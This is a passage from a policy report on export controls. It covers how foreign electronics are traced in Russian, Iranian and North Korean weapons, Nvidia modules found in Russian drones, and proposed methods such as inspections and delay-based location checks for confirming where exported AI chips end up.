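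Oreskovic reports that Huang also told the senators diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer". That matches the Houston case exactly, where Nvidia sold to Lenovo, Lenovo to Hao Global, and Hao Global to Fortune Global. It fits the other cases less well, because the Tampa supplier was allegedly a licensed distributor, Liaw was on the server builder's board, and Taiwan has charged one of Nvidia's own employees.

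Prosecutors made their allegations about Megaspeed five days after the hearing, and AsiaOne's *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) compares them with Huang's testimony to Congress. Huang testified that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list and that he continued a relationship with one of its former executives afterwards. The charges do not accuse him or Nvidia of taking part in the scheme. But Nvidia had seen at least one suspicious order well before May 2025. In February 2024, its reviewers tried and failed to verify the Thai company that wanted 600 servers with Nvidia chips.

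## Tracing commercial electronics in missiles and drones

Investigators tracing weapons electronics start with the part, often scorched or broken, and try to find out who sold it. Investigators of AI chip smuggling usually start with a sale and try to find out where the goods went. Much of the best evidence on weapons electronics comes from Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation whose teams have documented weapons in Ukraine since 2018. CAR supplied the field data for Hayes's 2025 study, published by the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

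### How investigators trace a part

A CAR team photographs the weapon where it was used, opens whatever electronics survive and records the markings on each part. These usually include the maker's logo, a part number and a date or batch code. Many makers print the date as four digits, two for the year and two for the week, so 2302 stands for 9 to 15 January 2023. CAR dated a Chinese-made voltage converter from a Shahed drone to that week. The drone was recovered in Ukraine on 22 April, so the converter had gone from the factory to the front in little more than three months.

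The date shows whether the factory made the part before or after a given control took effect, but not when anyone sold it. To trace the sale, investigators send the markings to the maker and ask who received the batch. CAR sent more than 1,500 of these requests between February 2022 and April 2025. If the maker names a distributor, CAR asks the distributor who bought the parts, and so on until a company cannot or will not answer. Makers often replied that the part was not under export control when they sold it.

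One of these chains involved North Korean ballistic missiles that Russia fired at Ukraine in 2024. In their navigation electronics, CAR found two components from the same European company, one made in November 2017 and the other in March 2021. The company had legally exported both through a distributor in Hong Kong, and the reported customers were three wholesalers in China. One wholesaler had attended China–North Korea trade shows since at least 2009, and another had bought components that turned up in missiles documented six months apart. Nobody outside the network knows who took the parts into North Korea, or when.

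CAR traced hundreds of supply chains to a handful of large distributors. These companies handle much of the ordinary trade in electronics, so some convergence would occur even if weapons makers chose their sellers at random. Enforcement agencies can still use the finding to decide where to ask first. CAR found no evidence that the manufacturers themselves had shipped missile or drone parts to Iran, to North Korea or, since the invasion, to Russia.

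### Foreign parts in the wreckage

Russia depended on foreign parts before the present controls. Five months into the war, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London had counted more than 450 foreign-made components in 27 Russian weapons and military systems, according to Dawn's *Western parts found in Russian weapons used in Ukraine, says think tank*. CAR has since recorded well over 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. Hayes uses a sample of 3,211 components to compare Russian missiles with Russian drones.

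| Weapons | Components examined | Foreign | Domestic | Origin unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian cruise and ballistic missiles | Part of the 3,211 | 52.5% | 36.2% | 11.2% |
| Russian drones | Part of the 3,211 | 67.7% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Shahed 136-type drones, built in Iran or Russia | Nearly 2,000, from 20 drones | All but 15 of the 1,400 or more identified | 9 Russian and 6 Iranian | Under 600 components |
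| One North Korean ballistic missile | More than 290 | All | None | None |

CAR can examine only the weapons it gets access to, and explosions destroy some of their parts. Its sample is therefore not random, and it doesn't include every part of any weapon. The parts recovered from the North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv on 2 January 2024 came mainly from its navigation system, so the findings cover the missile's electronics, not its airframe or rocket motor. CAR has found no evidence that North Korea makes chips for its own weapons.

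The unidentified parts make the shares uncertain, but the Russian share would still be higher in missiles than in drones even if every unidentified drone part were Russian. The share in drones would then be 32.3%, compared with 36.2% in missiles.

Estimates of the American share of parts in Russian weapons depend heavily on which parts the researcher counts. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) attributes 72% of the parts found to American companies, while CAR found American marks on a third of the components in Russian missiles and drones. The 72% figure comes from a Ukrainian government list of 2,797 foreign parts, which excludes Russian ones, but the paper describes it as a share of all parts found. This makes Russia look more dependent on the United States than it is.

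CAR has found nothing that directly confirms a popular story from the first months of the war, that Russian forces were stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for missile parts. The US commerce secretary made this claim to the Senate in May 2022. It may be wrong, because weapons makers can buy the parts new, even though they use the same kinds as appliance makers.

### How Russia, Iran and North Korea buy parts

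Russian companies bought many of their parts openly in Europe until 2022. KB Navis, for example, makes a satellite-navigation unit that CAR has found in several types of Russian missile. The company's European purchases stopped immediately after the invasion, and its trade with a company in China increased sharply. Another Russian company, Morion, makes oscillators, which provide timing signals for other electronics. CAR has found them in Iskander-M, Kinzhal and Kh-101 missiles. Hayes reports that in 2025 Morion was still importing goods from Europe, North America and Asia through a Chinese company that the United States had sanctioned but the European Union had not.

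Iran and North Korea have decades of experience evading export controls. The US Treasury identified the Iranian company Sahara Thunder as a defence ministry front, and said the company helped sell thousands of Shahed drones to Russia and set up production there. Leaked emails describe agreements to supply components, which involved an intermediary in the United Arab Emirates and part payment in gold. North Korea's military intelligence service ran Glocom, a company that claimed to be Malaysian.

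Most of the intermediaries that CAR has traced had no direct link to any of the three governments, although government-linked cases get the most attention. They were local distributors and online shops seeking a profit. Many supply chains since 2022 have started in or passed through China or Hong Kong, where a company needs no physical office and its real owner can live elsewhere. CAR found no sign that the authorities there knew about the transactions.

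### The Kh-69 and two explanations for its Russian parts

CAR documented almost 800 intact components from one Kh-69, a Russian air-launched cruise missile that Ukraine recovered near Kyiv on 28 August 2024. It sorted 466 of them by year of manufacture, and nearly half of these were Russian. The Russian share was 29% among parts dated 2021, 90% among those dated 2023 and 94% among those dated 2024. Markings on the missile showed that it dated from April to June 2024.

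These percentages compare parts of different ages inside a single missile, so they do not mean that the Kh-69 as a whole went from 29% to 94% Russian.

One explanation is that the controls worked. Russian factories had used foreign parts for years, and would have had little reason to switch so quickly if those parts were still easy to get. The other is that the controls made Russia build up its own suppliers, which no foreign government can cut off. Both can be true, since shortages often lead to substitutes, but they lead to different predictions. If the Russian parts are a costly stopgap, factories should return to foreign parts whenever smugglers can supply them. If substitution has succeeded, the Russian share should stay high even when smuggled parts are available, and Russian suppliers should move into parts that are harder to make, such as processors and programmable logic.

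The evidence from the Kh-69 missile is mixed. Of its 39 MOSFETs, a common type of transistor, 30 were Russian. Of its 71 voltage converters, only 20 were Russian and 37 came from American companies. All of these parts are fairly simple.

Ukrainian officials insist that Russia has not replaced the foreign components that are harder to substitute. In October 2025, Ukraine's Defence Intelligence published components from several missiles and dismissed Russian reports of "successes in domestic production", as quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals foreign components in Russian weapons* (2025). A year later it listed 37 components of the Kometa, an antenna system that protects Russian weapons against jamming, and Militarnyi's *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026) reports that most were American. In November 2026 the foreign minister counted more than 147 foreign parts in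 the Iskander-M and more than 115 in the jet-powered Geran-5 drone, according to h.ua's *Сибіга* (2026). These counts show that Russia still uses many foreign parts, but they leave out domestic ones, so they can't show whether the Russian share is growing. Ukraine also has an interest in stressing foreign supply while it asks for tighter sanctions.

Differences in delivery time could also explain at least some of the pattern. Imported parts pass through distributors, intermediaries and stockpiles before reaching a missile factory, while a Russian maker can deliver within weeks. A missile built in mid-2024 would therefore contain older foreign parts and newer Russian ones even if the factory had never changed what it bought. Russia also had stocks to use up. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that Russia's imports of the most sensitive chips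 from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, just before the invasion.

The controls didn't stop every new foreign part. About 210 of the 466 parts (45%) were Russian and dated from 2023. If those made up 90% of the parts from that year, about 23 foreign parts also dated from 2023. Many of the 210 may come from a few circuit boards that each use the same component repeatedly, so they could reflect only a handful of purchasing decisions.

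Comparing the full contents of Kh-69s built in different years would be a better test. CAR had documented only three of these missiles by April 2025, and the published percentages come from one of them. That missile is good evidence that Russia can make some of its own simple parts, but it provides little evidence of how far the controls were responsible.

### How the Common High Priority List works

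Companies and customs officers cannot examine every shipment of electronics, so the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom drew up the Common High Priority List (CHPL). It now contains 50 customs codes for goods that Russia wants for its weapons. They range from integrated circuits in Tier 1 to computer-controlled machine tools in Tier 4.B.

Other laws restrict the listed goods. The list itself is not a control, and ignoring it is not an offence. A seller checks whether its product's customs code is on the list and, if it is, examines the buyer, the stated use and the route more closely. Officials may also challenge a shipment at the point of export and let the seller withdraw it. Hayes argues that British authorities go further and use the list as a "back-door route to enforcement". They ask exporters to prove that they made proper checks, under threat of prosecution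 for breaking the Russia sanctions, although the law gives exporters a defence if they had no reasonable grounds for suspicion.

CAR compared the list with components from the Kh-69, North Korean missiles and Shahed-type drones, and found that less than 10% of the components fell outside it. Tier 1 chips made up about 40% of the Kh-69's components and more than a quarter of those in the drones. The match is approximate because different shippers use different codes for the same item.

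CAR concludes that the list covers the relevant goods accurately, while Hayes, in the second half of the same study, calls its range "poorly targeted". Both are right, because the list includes nearly everything these weapons makers need, but other customers buy nearly all of the listed goods. Code 854231, for instance, covers processors and controllers in general, including those in servers and washing machines. Even before the invasion, according to Risinger and colleagues, Russia bought a nearly negligible share of the sanctioning countries' exports of listed goods. A product's presence on the list is therefore a reason to look at the customer, but by itself it is hardly evidence of military use.

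### Volumes, routes and prices

Unlike wreckage, trade records can show whether Russia gets fewer of these goods. Bilousova and colleagues at the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) used records of individual Russian imports and found that sanctions had little lasting effect at first. Russia imported $8.77 billion worth of priority battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. Almost half came from producers based in the sanctioning countries.

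KSE's later findings are much more favorable to the controls. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the July edition of a quarterly report, found that the value of Russia's imports of listed goods had been down by more than half for an extended period. China now supplies about 75% of these goods, up from 25–30% before the war, and direct sales from the sanctioning countries have almost disappeared.

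The two results come from different data. Russia stopped publishing detailed customs figures in 2022, and the unofficial records that KSE used for 2023 have since become incomplete, so the newer reports rely on what other countries say they exported to Russia. The United Arab Emirates publishes no such figures by product, Kazakhstan's figures end in February 2024, and sellers have good reason to hide the trade. Risinger and colleagues compared the two kinds of record and found substantial under-reporting, apparently including by China and Hong Kong. Imports have probably fallen, but by less than the headline figure. Evidence may become scarcer still, because Russia's security service has classified data on foreign components in weapons, according to Militarnyi's *FSB Russia Classifies Data on Foreign Components in Russian Weapons* (2026), although people in Ukraine can still read the markings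 on the chips.

The routes differ by type of product.

| Tier | Goods | Russian supply since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Hong Kong is the main source but has barely replaced earlier Dutch sales |
| 2 | Wireless and satellite-navigation equipment, passive components | Western exports of network equipment to Russia's customs-union partners rose |
| 3.A | Other electronic components, navigation equipment, cameras | China supplied 95% of power converters in 2025 |
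| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts and other mechanical parts | Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand replaced much of the Western supply |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Russia pays well above world prices |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | Imports rose, at about four times what China charges others |

For processors and some other chips, Hong Kong took over the sales Western countries had lost. Risinger and Hilgenstock think the goods may still be mostly Western but now pass through Hong Kong on the way.

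India is the clearest case of a route that closed. It sold Russia at most about $10 million worth of Tier 3.A goods in an average month of 2023, but $137 million worth in August 2024. An executive order from December 2023 allowed the United States to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for sensitive goods, and in July 2024 a senior US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks about doing so. By September, monthly sales were down to $7 million. A fall of 95% in one month is hard to explain by ordinary changes in demand, though the timing does not prove that US pressure caused it.

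Prices have also risen, though estimates of the increase differ. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid in 2025, a premium of about 300%. Across all suppliers, though, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war and appears to have fallen recently. Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. Suppose China sells a type of part to other customers for $1 and to Russia for $4, while the world average, which includes expensive Western parts, is $3. Russia then pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world price. Russia's other suppliers also charge it a smaller premium over world prices than China does. Some of the premium may reflect better or re-exported Western goods, because customs records don't show whether a higher price is a mark-up or the result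 of a better product under the same code.

Bank of Finland economists Iikka Korhonen and Heli Simola found that the prices of export-controlled Chinese goods shipped to Russia rose by an average of 87% between 2021 and 2024 (The Moscow Times, 2025). The value of Chinese ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13% (Fortune, 2025), so the price per unit doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 = 2.02). Turkish exporters charged Russia 25% to 55% more for sanctioned goods. The study covered machines and mechanical appliances (RBC-Ukraine), so it is only indirect evidence about chips.

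In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) report a less encouraging finding, that non-sanctioning countries had fully replaced the lost exports for two-thirds of strategic products. Total imports could still have fallen sharply if the remaining third contains the most valuable goods. Korhonen and Simola likewise found, in trade data from 2018 to 2023, that Russia had replaced some but not all sanctioned goods. Lower volumes matter more than higher prices. If each of 100 parts in a drone costs $15 more, the drone costs an extra $1,500, which a government at war will usually pay.

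### Nvidia's Jetson modules in Russian weapons

Jetson modules are a tiny part of this trade. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, counts nine Nvidia entries in the Ukrainian government's database of weapon components. That database had 6,377 entries from 214 weapon units on 13 November 2026 (War & Sanctions, *Foreign components in weapons*). Unlike a voltage converter, though, a Jetson module with a camera and a trained model can keep a drone navigating or following a target after jamming has cut its radio link.

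In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it says can choose its own targets. The drone has only one satellite-navigation module and probably finds its way by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* explains that the drone's Nvidia Jetson Orin module was inside a Leetop A203, a small Chinese computer. Most of the other parts are also Chinese. A customs check for Nvidia products could easily miss a module sold inside a Chinese computer.

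About a month later, a Ukrainian military official reported another Orin in the MS001, a version of the Shahed that the official said identifies targets on its own. The public evidence for that ability is mostly the official's statement. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the modules are consumer-grade products for students, developers and start-ups, that it does not sell them in Russia, and that it would cut off any distributor that violated US export controls.

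On 12 August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported that the new S-71M Monochrome cruise missile contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. It said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* identifies the module as an Orin NX with 16 GB of memory. Nvidia released the Orin NX in 2023, a year after closing its Russian offices, so the missile's makers cannot have taken it from a pre-war stockpile.

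*Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Shilov, 2026) describes such hardware as uncontrolled. That is broadly true for most destinations, but US rules restrict its sale to Russia. The controls failed here because somebody bought the module outside Russia and passed it on.

The most serious case is an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza summarises a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian officials attributed the deaths to a Molniya drone that acted without an operator. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Investigators found cameras and Jetson Orin modules in the drones but no antennas for contacting an operator. The module in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so investigators could view its stored terrain images and examine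 code that they said showed what kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed to the newspaper that they were Jetson Orins. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Jackson adds that the fact-checking site Snopes found no credible evidence against the account but withheld a rating because the Russian side had not confirmed it. The technical details support the claim that nobody was steering the drone. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused with no human in the loop. A person probably still chose the petrol station, because investigators say the operator programs the general target and the drone then picks something at the site, such as a propane tank.

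Nvidia's reply to the missile find, that it cannot track products after sale, is partly convincing, because the company cannot know who buys a second-hand module. But if investigators can still read the module's serial number, Nvidia should be able to find the first buyer. Not all of the trade is second-hand, either, because it is too large to come from a few students selling their old kits. Jackson cites a 2024 Reuters report, based on customs data from the research group C4ADS, that about $17.6 million worth of Nvidia goods entered Russia through Hong Kong shippers in the last five months of 2023. These included Jetson TX2 systems, an older model.

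### Liability, serial numbers and end-use rules

Most reform proposals would make sellers more responsible for what happens after a sale. Bilousova and colleagues argue that effective control has to begin when a manufacturer first sells to a distributor, because goods become harder to trace with every later sale. They want governments to investigate companies, impose meaningful fines and define what counts as negligence. CAR found that many supply chains run through a few large distributors, which strengthens the case for making distributors responsible too.

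A distributor cannot rely on the size of an order to spot a weapons maker, because a maker of garage-door openers might order the same number of chips. Hayes cites an estimate that Russia produced 4,700 or more Shahed-type drones in the first eight months of 2024. If each drone contains one chip of a particular type, the factory needs about 4,700 of them. Distributors sell small chips on reels that often hold 2,500, so two reels would cover the eight months.

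The distributor therefore has to find out who the customer is, and the cost depends on how the duty is written. A check that takes half an hour of an employee's time might cost $20, which is little for a $5,000 order but more than the value of a $15 order of samples. A duty to identify each business customer once, and to look again at large orders or risky destinations, would cost far less than a duty to investigate every sale. Stockholm School of Economics (2026) advises companies to have a second person review the screening and to pay special attention to branches in places such as Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Large distributors can afford this, but small ones may refuse customers in those places instead.

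Liability also works badly if the distributor lacks the information to spot a suspicious purchase. Hayes points out that the original manufacturer can often recognise one when its distributors can't. The Ukrainian government proposes that manufacturers write the checks into their distributors' contracts, and that they investigate and trace the supply chain whenever their parts turn up in a weapon. The duty to investigate is easier to justify because it requires nothing of manufacturers until there is evidence of a problem.

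Unique serial numbers make sense for a Jetson module that costs several hundred dollars. For a part that costs a few cents, the marking might be cheap, but every distributor would have to record thousands of numbers per reel, and a smuggler could grind them off. Batch records would provide much of the same information. In 2023, CAR found a Japanese component in a Shahed that matched one from drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. Without individual serial numbers, the manufacturer established that the components belonged to a batch it had sent to a Hong Kong company in 2017. If distributors also had to record which customer received which batch, investigators could trace more parts past the first sale. They would still learn this only after the weapon had been fired, so the records would mainly help stop the next order.

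Hayes's preferred reform is a broader end-use rule. British and European rules on unlisted goods apply mainly to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Hayes would require a licence for any goods, listed or unlisted, whenever the exporter knew, had been told or had reason to suspect that a prohibited use could occur. The rule would start with items for drones and could apply worldwide, so an exporter could not ignore that parts were likely bound for a drone factory just because they were going to Turkey first.

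The American experience suggests that end-use licensing rules will have only modest effects. Hayes notes that the US already requires a licence for any item, including EAR99 goods, that is meant for certain missiles and drones in 22 countries. Yet American companies' marks are on a third of the components in Russian missiles and drones, and on 48% of those in the Iranian drones and North Korean missiles. A rule based on the exporter's knowledge has little effect when the exporter knows only that the buyer is a wholesaler in Hong Kong. It also doesn't cover parts made outside the participating countries, which Hayes considers a growing problem.

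A "reason to suspect" standard could also hurt legitimate buyers. Farmers, surveyors and hobbyists use drones with the same motors, receivers and cameras, and a nervous seller may refuse an Indian start-up when it would have supplied a similar one in France. Governments could limit this by publishing specific warning signs and answering exporters' questions quickly. They could also require sellers to tell customers what they already know about the export controls on a part. Hayes describes a British control on aircraft and drone parts that applies only to Iran. Companies that don't trade with Iran often don't record it, so a customer who later resells the parts there can plausibly claim that nobody told them.

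## Checking where chips are and deterring violations

Investigators usually identify a missile's microcontroller only after the missile has struck. A training accelerator works in a data centre for years and has a serial number, a network connection and an owner who will probably want to buy more. Somebody could therefore check on it while it is in use, though so far hardly anyone does. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips will end up after export.

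### Ten checks and what each would miss

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten checks that they think the United States could introduce within about a year.

| Check | What a pass shows | Main cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the documents of randomly chosen chips | The paperwork agrees from the maker to the declared site | Staff time, though software could do much of it | Forged papers, and resale by a foreign company |
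| Site inspection | The chips were there that day | Travel, trained inspectors and access to the building | Removal after the visit, and remote use by a banned customer |
| Fixed cameras | The equipment in view has stayed in place | Tamper-resistant cameras and their installation | Dummy machines and faked video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Staff can show the machines the auditor asks for | The auditor's time | A well-staged room, and removal afterwards |
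| Short-notice return of random chips | The owner can produce those chips within a day or two | A chip register, shipping, and secure storage at embassies | Small diversions, and remote use |
| Delay-based location | The chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | Chips in transit or storage, and remote use |
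| Enhanced customer checks | The buyer has no known link to a restricted company | Compliance staff and company databases | A well-hidden owner, and resale after the sale |
| Audit of the customer checks | The exporter asked the right questions | Auditors' fees | Customers whom the exporter failed to report |
| Comparing the stated use with the buyer's business | The order makes sense for that company | Searches of local records | A real business that acts as a front |
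| Audit of rented computing | How much each cloud customer used | Access to the cloud company's logs and bills | A customer who splits the work between clouds |

Avellar and Grunewald rate site inspections, random returns and delay-based location as highly effective. They rate document tracing and use comparisons as weak, and the other methods as medium. These ratings are their own judgements, and they have not tested the methods against smugglers.

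Document tracing works best against careless or moderately skilled offenders. An auditor picks some chips at random and compares their licence, invoice, export filing, carrier tracking data and warehouse receiving log. If the invoice lists 64 servers but the warehouse logged 48, the auditor asks for an explanation. However, the records often end at the first foreign reseller.

Inspectors need an accurate list of the chips that should be at a site. BIS requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from data centres in its validated end-user programme, but its general record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs. After the staged Super Micro inspection, Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm the identity of everyone who shows them round, look for tampered labels and check that the machines work. Their best safeguard, described in a footnote, is for the inspector to have a chip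 switched on and make it sign a message with its internal key, which a replica can't do.

Inspections can also miss violations at sites that inspectors do not visit. International nuclear inspectors relied heavily on visits to Iraqi facilities in the 1980s and missed a secret weapons programme. Visits to approved data centres would likewise reveal little about chips that a front company had never installed there.

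Inspecting by video saves the cost of travel but gives the owner more chances to cheat, because software can now generate false images in real time. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving each fixed camera a built-in certificate to prove its identity and placing it within view of another camera. On a guided tour, the auditor would ask staff to do unpredictable things, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack.

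Random returns are the most unusual proposal. BIS would choose serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or a similar office. A few of these requests can reveal a large diversion:

**Chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number requested)**

If an owner has sent half its chips to China, BIS has a 97% chance of detecting this with five requests. If only 5% are missing, five requests give a 23% chance, and BIS would need 59 for a 95% chance. The burden on honest owners is modest, because data centres already replace failed chips. In a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

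The deadline is a weakness because a flight from Hong Kong to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler could retrieve one chip in time if the Chinese buyer were willing to take a server apart. Doing that 59 times would be much harder. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, is more sceptical than Avellar and Grunewald. It assesses methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that CSET found only physical inspections and delay-based location meet all four criteria, and that postal and video inspections fall short on security.

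CSET also simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about costs and smuggling. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based location. This strongly supports using delay-based location as a first screen, but CSET would keep inspections for following up leads, because inspectors can look inside a building and interview its manager.

Customer checks are meant to catch chips that stay where they should be but serve the wrong company. Under the enhanced version, an exporter would identify the buyer's owners, directors and sites, and screen them against the US restricted-party lists. An auditor would then confirm that the exporter had done this properly. Neither step helps much if the company databases are out of date or the buyer has hidden its owner well.

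Avellar and Grunewald proposed auditing rented computing before BIS began to restrict renting in November 2026. Such audits could now help enforce that rule. They would calculate each customer's total use by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the number of chips, the time in use and the share of capacity the customer used. The November rule limits the capacity available to a customer, so the auditor mainly needs logs showing how many chips each customer had at once. To catch a customer who exceeds the limit by renting from several companies, the companies would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

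### How a reply's delay limits the distance

In delay-based location, a trusted server sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored inside it and sends back the signature. The server times the exchange and checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, replaying an old reply doesn't work.

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 km of distance:

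**Maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms**

Suppose a licensed chip should be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the server is in Singapore. A signed reply arrives after 2.4 ms, so the chip is at most 240 km away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 ms. Detours and slow equipment only add delay, so the 240 km limit holds whatever the cable's route or the chip's processing time.

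A fast reply shows that the chip is somewhere it is allowed to be, but a slow reply is only a reason to investigate. If the reply took 25 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 2,500 km. It might be in Hainan, or it might be in Johor behind a slow connection.

A microwave link carries signals at almost 300 km per ms, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 km per ms of reply time instead of 100. The 2.4 ms reply would then put the chip within 360 km, which still rules out China. Several servers can narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same district.

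The reply shows only where the key is. If an owner can extract the key from the chip, a cheap computer in Johor can send the reply while the chip runs in Shenzhen. An intruder who takes over a trusted server can also falsify the times it records.

### How variable delay weakens the bound

The server must accept the slower replies that honest chips sometimes send, or it will accuse innocent owners. This gives a cheat some room. If the slowest acceptable reply takes *T* and the fastest honest one takes *T*ₘᵢₙ, a chip that can answer as fast as the fastest honest chip can spend the difference on extra distance:

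**Distance an owner can hide in km = 100 × (*T* − *T*ₘᵢₙ)**

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) simulated a way to reduce that difference. A 5G radio in the same package as the accelerator would send the reply without using the owner's software or the public internet. To cheat, the owner would have to move the chip to a restricted region and relay its radio traffic by fibre to an approved mobile cell. The simulation compared ordinary 5G with a low-latency service designed for uses such as remote surgery.

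| | Ordinary 5G | Low-latency 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Slowest accepted reply | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Spread (before rounding) | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Estimated distance an owner can hide | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Replies rejected with a 250 km relay | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| Replies rejected with a 1,000 km relay | 0.4% | 100% |
| Relay length at which every reply fails | 2,000 km | 300 km |

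Most of the variation on ordinary 5G comes from waiting for permission to transmit. A device gets a slot only once every 10 ms, so a message delayed by a relay often goes out in the same slot it would have used anyway. The low-latency service offers a slot every 1.25 ms. The estimate of 3,928 km for ordinary 5G is pessimistic because it is determined by the two fastest replies out of 20,000. Even so, with ordinary 5G a chip in the Chinese city of Nanning could easily pass for one in Hanoi, about 330 km away.

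Repeating the test catches shorter relays. The researchers set the limit so that one honest reply in 1,000 fails, and flagged any chip that failed at least nine times in 1,000 attempts. Each set of 1,000 attempts would wrongly flag about one honest chip in a million. In the simulation, the test caught 14 of 20 chips behind a 50 km relay and all 20 behind a 100 km relay.

Rajaraman and colleagues simulated one chip in an otherwise empty cell, so their figures may not apply to a data centre with thousands of chips. Their design also needs new hardware and a private mobile cell at every site, so it can't be used on accelerators already sold. An internet-based system can recover some accuracy more cheaply by sending many messages and using the fastest reply, since congestion can only slow a reply.

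How soon an internet-based system could work depends partly on who is trying to defeat it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier proposal from the institute where Grunewald works, found that a software-only version was feasible and relatively inexpensive, and engineers have since built a basic prototype for the H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years. It also warns that the H100's protection against loading older, less secure firmware is probably too weak, so new chips might be necessary. Both views are reasonable, because a system that verifies a treaty between major powers has to withstand government laboratories that can take chips apart, while one that enforces export controls can do some good by catching resellers who lack that ability.

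### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required security mechanisms on chips classified under 3A090 and 4A090 before export, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026.

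The committee's version of the bill gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone to a country of concern. The department can choose the mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that site audits and timed signals are both options, and that one is enough. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. This criticism is fair, because the owner of an empty data centre can prepare for a visit it expects. The department could fix this in its regulations.

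Like the MATCH Act, the bill is part of the negotiated defence bill and was not yet law on 9 December 2026. Techkoll reported that the text would go to the House Rules Committee that day and then to both chambers for a final vote. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days.

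The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology works. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

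Nvidia's actions support Foster's account. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that reports on the condition of a customer's chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software uses communication delays and data from the servers to assess whether chips are where they should be. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far, a small share of the millions the industry sells each year.

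Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the owner can disable or remove the software, because it runs on the owner's machines. It is therefore most useful when Nvidia knows which chips should be sending signals. A buyer whose 2,000 servers sent no signals would have to explain why, and replicas could not send any. But the buyer could claim for some months that the servers were still in storage.

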